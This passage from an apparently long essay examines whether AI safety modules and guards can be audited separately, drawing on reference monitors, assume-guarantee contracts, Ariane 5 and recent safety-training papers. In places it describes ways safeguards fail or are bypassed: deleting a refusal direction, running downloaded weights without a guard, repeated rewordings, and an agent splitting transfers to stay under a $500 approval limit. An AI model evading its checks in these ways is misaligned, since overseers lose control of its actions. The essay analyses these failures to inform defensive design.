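The designers fix the intrinsic cost (IC), and learning cannot change it. TC comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The guardrail objectives in LeCun's more recent work are part of the same approach.

This design separates wants from beliefs, as decision theory does, so designers could in principle edit only the intrinsic cost. The module could also stop any plan whose predicted outcome was bad enough.

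But the module can only evaluate outcomes that the world model predicts. Suppose a household robot's module gives a penalty of 1 for each second of a journey and 1,000 for hitting a child. A short route past a playroom takes 10 seconds, and a longer one takes 15. If the world model predicts a 1% chance of a collision on the short route, that route's expected penalty is 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20, so the robot takes the longer one. If the world model predicts no chance of a collision, the short route's expected penalty is 10, and the robot takes it even though its values are the same.

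A fixed intrinsic cost is easy to define for a low battery, because a sensor measures the charge directly. But a fixed cost for deceiving someone would have to depend on a representation of deception that the agent had learned. If further learning changed that representation, the same formula would penalise something else. LeCun's paper is a proposal with no experiments, so it doesn't show whether designers could avoid this problem.

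### Safety taught throughout training

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Mid-Training* that separating safety is a mistake, because a safe answer depends on the same abilities as a useful one: understanding what the user wants, knowing the relevant facts and thinking through the consequences. For example, knowing how account recovery works helps someone assist a locked-out user and notice when a request would let a stranger into the account. On this view, a model should learn safety together with general reasoning, before the fine-tuning that turns it into a chatbot.

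The researchers took 185,000 prompts, some about safety and some about ordinary tasks such as maths. For each prompt, the model they planned to train wrote a short document under a fixed set of headings, including the goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer. Another model rejected poor examples, and the original model trained on the rest, which totalled about 200 million tokens.

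The table shows the average attack success rate across seven safety tests. "General fine-tuning" means later training on examples that contained nothing about safety.

| Qwen3 model | Base | Base, then general fine-tuning | Mid-trained | Mid-trained, then general fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 30.4% | 26.3% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| 4 billion | 34.1% | 13.6% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
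| 8 billion | 25.4% | 11.6% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The mid-trained models were much safer at every size, and general fine-tuning did little to undo this. They also did better than the base models on general tasks, probably partly because they had learned to answer questions at all. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same on general tasks as a version trained on a stronger model's answers without mid-training.

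General fine-tuning also made the base models safer, although it included no safety examples. This is probably because the fine-tuning answers used the same style of reasoning about what the user wants and what might follow. The result supports Zhao and colleagues' main claim, as does the rise in BAR's safety score before the model had a safety expert.

The most convincing comparison is with other methods that introduce safety early. The researchers fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models either on a balanced mixture of safety and general examples or on general examples alone. Leaving out the safety examples raised the attack success rate from 5.0% to 15.9% for one of the other methods and from 4.6% to 18.0% for another. For the mid-trained model, the rate rose only from 3.4% to 5.1%, even though mid-training had used far less text than either of those methods. Reinforcement learning gave a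 similar result. Leaving out safety prompts and rewards lowered the final safety score of a 4-billion-parameter base model by 13.2 points, but lowered the mid-trained version's score by only 1.4 points.

The stage of training matters as well as the data. Attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time when the researchers used the reasoning examples for ordinary fine-tuning, the same as with their standard fine-tuning data, but 7.5% of the time when they used the same examples for mid-training. The proportion of unsafe prompts also matters. A model trained only on unsafe prompts resisted every attack but refused far too many harmless requests. The best overall results came when a quarter of the prompts were unsafe.

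These experiments measured the models' behaviour, not their internals. They show that safety lasts longer when it is taught alongside general reasoning, but not that the two use the same parameters. A mid-trained model might still have a refusal direction that someone could delete. The main experiments also tested whether safety survives harmless training, not whether it survives a deliberate attempt to remove it.

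BAR and safety mid-training are both meant to stop later training from eroding safety. BAR keeps the safety expert away from training on other subjects, while mid-training connects safety to abilities that such training will reinforce. Nobody has compared them on the same model. An external guard is easy to update, but anyone who obtains the model's weights can run the model without it. Safety learned in mid-training is copied along with the weights, but a developer who wants to change one rule about biology has no separate part to edit.

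## Can a safety module be audited on its own?

Developers can replace an outside guard without changing the model it protects. Certifying the guard separately is harder, because people want to use the certificate to judge the whole system. This is the test of separate auditability, and computer security engineers faced a version of it decades before today's chatbots.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. A user who could write programs might then take control of the operating system and read secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan to prevent this, based on a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks a table of permissions and allows or blocks the attempt. The table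 might let a clerk read the payroll file but not change it.

Anderson gave three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson equates the third requirement with provable correctness. The panel hoped that engineers could then certify a whole system by checking only a small part of it, and a safety module is supposed to offer the same benefit.

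The second requirement is strict because Anderson counts any program that skips the check as part of the security apparatus, so that program must meet the other two requirements as well. His example was GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system therefore counted as part of the security apparatus, and with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

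The same rule makes many safety modules larger than they look. If a router decides whether a safety expert runs, the router is part of the safety module, and so are the shared layers that supply its input. Krishna and colleagues switch on their alignment adapter only when a classifier flags a request, and they acknowledge that the method depends on the classifier's accuracy.

Parts inside a transformer are also hard to protect from tampering. The residual stream has no equivalent of protected memory, so any later layer can cancel what a safety module wrote there. An outside guard on the developer's own servers is much easier to protect. It does worse on size, since even a small guard with 25 million parameters has about 100 times as many as GCOS III had instructions. Parameters and instructions are not equivalent, but programmers at least wrote each instruction for a purpose that a reader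 could try to work out.

A reference monitor's task is also easier. The permission table settles whether the clerk may change the payroll file, but no table lists every harmful request. Without an exact definition of a correct answer, nobody can prove that a guard always gives one, so auditors have to rely on tests. Anderson wrote that if skilled attackers try to break into a system and fail, its security is still unknown. That seems too strict for a guard that nobody can prove correct, because many failed attacks are some evidence that a successful one takes effort. They are much weaker evidence about kinds of attack that nobody tried.

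### What a certificate assumes

Even a perfect reference monitor depends on things outside it. Anderson lists several, including reliable identification of users, locked rooms, protected communication lines and working hardware.

Computer scientists use assume–guarantee reasoning to make this kind of dependence explicit. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) write the specification of a part as E ⇒ M, meaning that the part guarantees M if its environment satisfies E. For example, a circuit's specification may assume that each input wire carries a 0 or a 1. If a wire carries a voltage halfway between them, the circuit can behave bizarrely without violating its specification. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets.

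Stating an assumption does not make it true. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a keyboard system that works properly if the user presses one key at a time, but cannot stop the user from pressing two at once. This matters more for AI safety than for keyboards, because some users will look for inputs that violate the assumptions.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes the simplest way to combine such guarantees. The argument would apply to a safety module inside a network as follows.

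1. The module refuses every dangerous request, assuming that the earlier layers mark the request as dangerous and the later layers act on the module's decision.
2. The earlier layers do mark every dangerous request, and the later layers do act on every decision.
3. Therefore the system refuses every dangerous request.

An audit of the module alone can establish only the first step. The second is a claim about the rest of the network.

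Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. One contract requires the brakes to stop the car in time if they receive the signal "red". Another must guarantee that a neural network recognises a red light, which is much harder to establish. A 1,000 by 600 pixel colour picture has 256^1,800,000 possible values, too many to check individually. The researchers propose grouping similar training examples that share a label, then using a solver to prove that the network gives the same label everywhere in the region around each group. While the car is driving, a guard would check for pictures outside the proven regions and trigger a safe action.

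The researchers had already tried the region method on a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions. It has 300 hidden neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. They proved 177 regions safe, although in 52 of these the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. These are real guarantees, but a module that reads a language model's residual stream may have thousands of inputs, none with a plain meaning like distance. The proofs also show only that the network is consistent within a region. The researchers have to assume, from the examples they started with, that the label is correct for every point there.

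A part can also pass its audit and then fail when someone reuses it in a system where the assumptions no longer hold. The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the two systems that measured its position and movement had failed at the same time. The designers had taken them from Ariane 4, and Tim Furniss reported in *Flight International* that nobody had tested them for the new launch environment. In findings that Robert Eachus quoted in an online discussion, the inquiry said that the designers had left one variable related to horizontal speed unprotected against excessive values. The variable could not get that high so early in the flight on Ariane 4, and nobody had fully analysed what values it might take.

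ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* tells engineers to identify "all implicit assumptions made by the code" about the values it receives. The equivalent for a safety module would be a list of every property of the earlier layers' signals that the module depends on. Developers would have to check the list again whenever further training changed those layers.

When two parts rely on each other, auditing them separately can show that something never happens, but may not show that something eventually happens. Suppose two monitors are each specified never to approve a dangerous request, assuming that the other never does. Neither can be the first to approve one, so neither ever will, and the circular argument is sound. Now suppose each is specified to eventually alert a person to a dangerous request, assuming that the other eventually does. Both can meet this specification by waiting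 for each other forever, so that no one is alerted. Abadi and Lamport prove that the circular argument works, under mild conditions, when every assumption is that something never happens.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a safety module makes a mistake on 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests when the earlier layers describe the request correctly. The earlier layers omit the hazard from 3 in 100 dangerous requests, and the module always misses a hazard that they omit. The system catches a request only if both stages work, so the share it misses is

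1 − 0.97 × 0.999 = 3.1%

An auditor could verify the module's error rate fairly easily. If the module handled 3,000 randomly chosen, correctly described requests without a mistake, the auditor could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.1%. But the whole system misses 3.1% of requests, and making the module perfect would only reduce that to 3.0%.

Even the 3.1% figure is an average over ordinary requests, and attackers can choose their requests. If each new wording of a request had an independent 3.1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts. Abadi and Lamport (1994) point out more generally, in *Open Systems in TLA*, that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment.

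The result would be different for a guard that read the text of the conversation directly and had to approve every reply. If that guard missed 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, the system could not miss more than that, however bad the model behind it was. An auditor could then certify the guard without examining the model. But the guard would have to recognise hazards without a description from the earlier layers, so it would need much of the knowledge those layers provide.

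### Narrow inputs or informed judgement

A safety module that receives only 20 yes-or-no signals is easy to audit because it has 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million, and a computer could test every one. However, some other part has to set those signals. A module that takes in a whole message of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test exhaustively. The two modules illustrate Fodor's contrast between encapsulated systems and central cognition.

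A guard with access to everything may still lack the knowledge to interpret it. Suppose someone asks a medical model what dose of a drug to give a small child, and the model answers with a dose ten times too high. A guard with no knowledge of pharmacology will miss the error, because the question is reasonable and the reply is polite.

In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) make a related argument about models specialised in maths, code or medicine. Specialised training often weakens a model's safety, so some methods use a safer general-purpose model to influence the specialised model's choice of tokens as it writes. They argue that the general-purpose model is an unreliable guide when the right token depends on knowledge it lacks, because it then cannot distinguish an unsafe answer from one that is merely wrong. They present this as an empirical description that evidence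 could refute, not as a universal principle.

Their most striking figure is weaker evidence than it appears. A maths model's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7% when a general model, Qwen3-8B, guided it. But 84.8% of the wrong results contained the correct answer. The guide had kept the model writing after it had answered, and the test scored a later number. Three other guides lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. The experiment shows that a guide can disrupt a specialist model, but not whether the guide can recognise harm.

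The paper's own method, CREST, uses the guide to determine which way to push the specialist's internal activity, but it relies on the specialist's own internal states to detect danger because the guide lacks the necessary knowledge. CREST reduced the share of insecure programs that a coding model wrote from 18% to 14%, a modest improvement of about 14 programs out of 351. Two methods that let the guide influence the choice of tokens resulted in 17% and 18%. In medicine, where the specialist already refused 99% of unsafe requests, CREST made no difference, and one of the other methods raised the rate to 100%.

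CREST gives up encapsulation to get this information. Developers have to calibrate it separately for each subject and each pair of models, using 100 example prompts. As with adapters, retraining the model could make this calibration inaccurate, so a certificate for the detector would apply only to one version of the model it reads.

### Ways around the conflict

Some rules need little context. A program can enforce the rule that an AI agent may not transfer more than $500 without a person's approval, because it only has to compare two numbers. Guards that look for particular kinds of content fall somewhere in between. Krishna and colleagues trained small stand-alone guards that were good at detecting unsafe requests but poor at detecting made-up content in summaries.

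Anderson also thought that narrow systems were easier to secure. He wrote that the Air Force's existing machines could support a secure database query system, as long as it checked every reference to the data and users could not write their own programs. The remaining danger was a "trap door" that someone might have hidden in the underlying software. People want general-purpose AI for the same reason that the Air Force wanted general programming, so restricting a model this far would remove much of its value.

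Narrow rules also tend to grow. An agent can get around the $500 limit by making ten transfers of $499, so the module needs a record of earlier transfers. It may then need data on which accounts belong to the same person. Each addition closes a gap but gives the auditor more to check.

Another approach is to let the module use rich information, but only through a precisely specified interface. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose this for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", a vision system would report the evidence for the label, the place and time it applies to, how uncertain it is, and the conditions in which the system is reliable. When those conditions failed, the system would have to report "unknown".

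This would make updates easier. If a new vision system met the same contracts and preserved the same meanings, engineers would not necessarily have to verify the whole car again. But a report can have the correct format and still be wrong, and Zheng and colleagues warn that such an error invalidates the reasoning that follows. The omitted hazards in the invented example are errors of this kind. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't test whether the complete approach works. The approach may also suit cars better than chatbots, because the label "intends harm" is much harder to check than "pedestrian", which an engineer can compare with what is in the road.

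Incomplete assurance can still be useful. Zheng and colleagues build on an older design called Simplex, in which a capable but unverified controller runs the machine while a monitor checks whether the conditions for safe operation still hold. If the monitor detects that they don't, a simple, verified controller takes over and might, for example, make a drone hover. They describe this as separating capability from authority. The backup controller is easier to verify because it can be far less capable than the main one.

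For a chatbot, the obvious backup is to refuse or to let a weaker model answer. Stopping is riskier for an agent in the middle of a task. If it stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, doctors may be unable to use either copy. The monitor also has to recognise when to intervene, which involves the same trade-off between narrow inputs and informed judgement. The design is still useful because it guarantees that the backup will behave safely if it takes over in the conditions its proof covers.

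### Removing a hazard and removing a safeguard

Methods such as GRAM and REX put hazardous knowledge in parts that developers can delete to make the model safer, so an attacker gains nothing by deleting them. Deleting a safeguard, such as a module that refuses questions about virology, may help an attacker a lot, because the model keeps its dangerous abilities and nothing restrains them.

The loss of a safeguard is also harder to notice than the loss of a knowledge module. If a model accidentally lost its virology module, virologists would soon complain about its answers. Ordinary users of a model that had lost its safeguard would see the same answers as before, perhaps with fewer annoying refusals, so developers would have to test the safeguard regularly to find out that it was gone.

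Despite this asymmetry, hazardous knowledge isn't easy to audit. Auditors don't need to understand a part that the developer has deleted, but they do have to check that the remaining parts don't contain the same knowledge. With REX, much of the hazardous knowledge remained after Jin and colleagues deleted the new experts. For a safeguard, auditors have to show that it works and that dangerous replies can't bypass it. Either audit therefore involves testing the whole system.

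Deleting knowledge can also make a model worse at recognising dangerous requests. A model without virology knowledge might translate a dangerous laboratory protocol without recognising the danger. The deletion probably still helps overall, because the user would have to get the protocol from somewhere else.

Designers can reduce the danger of losing a safeguard by making the system stop when the safeguard is missing. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this principle "fail-safe defaults", which means basing access on permission rather than exclusion. Similarly, springs hold a lift's brake closed and electric power holds it open, so a power cut stops the lift. An AI company could program its servers to withhold every reply until a guard approves it, so that users would get no replies if the guard crashed.

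Krishna and colleagues use the opposite default for their combined adapters, so the unmodified model answers unless the classifier flags the request. They suggest that the intervention could instead grow gradually stronger as the estimated risk rises. This would make the system more robust to the classifier's mistakes, but less modular.

A fail-safe default protects against a guard that is missing, but not against one that runs and approves a reply it should have blocked. It also requires the developer to control the computer the model runs on, because anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without waiting for approval.

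Saltzer and Schroeder also say that a system should check every access to every object. For a simple chatbot, this might mean checking the text it sends to the user. An agent that can run programs, send emails and edit files can cause harm through any of these actions. A guard that reads only the agent's final message therefore doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that it always be invoked.

### One safeguard or several

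Anderson wanted the Air Force to concentrate its security functions in one or a few modules and have cleared staff build them in a secure environment. Panel member Clark Weissman described a similar approach in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*. The designers isolated the control mechanism so that people could examine it closely, but they treated security as "a total system problem" that included hardware, communications and staff.

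Concentrating a safeguard in one place makes it easier to check and update, but also gives an attacker a single target, as the refusal direction shows. Several safeguards would be harder to remove, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Ariane 5 carried a backup inertial system, but it ran the same software as the main one, and values too large for that software disabled both.

The invented system from earlier shows how much depends on this. The table compares several ways to improve it.

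| Change | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| Add a second module that reads the same earlier layers | 3.0% |
| Improve the earlier layers so that they omit 1 hazard in 100 | 1.1% |
| Add an outside guard that misses 10% of hazards, independently | 0.3% |

The second module hardly helps, even if its mistakes are independent of the first module's, because neither can catch a hazard that the earlier layers omitted. The outside guard is 100 times more likely to make a mistake than the original module, yet adding it cuts missed requests by 90%. A developer with these numbers should put little effort into perfecting the module and much more into finding a guard that fails in different cases.

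Real guards are unlikely to be fully independent. Two guards trained on similar examples may both miss an unusual kind of request, even if they read the text through separate networks. Anthropic found that its internal probe and its external classifier made different mistakes, which is encouraging, but attackers can search for a request that gets past both. Multiplying the two error rates would then underestimate the risk. To measure how often both guards fail, an auditor has to test them together, which takes many more examples because joint failures are rarer.

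More safeguards also mean more false alarms. If two guards each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, their errors are independent, and either can block a reply, together they wrongly block 1.99%. A developer who can accept only 1% has to make both guards more lenient and lose some of the extra protection.
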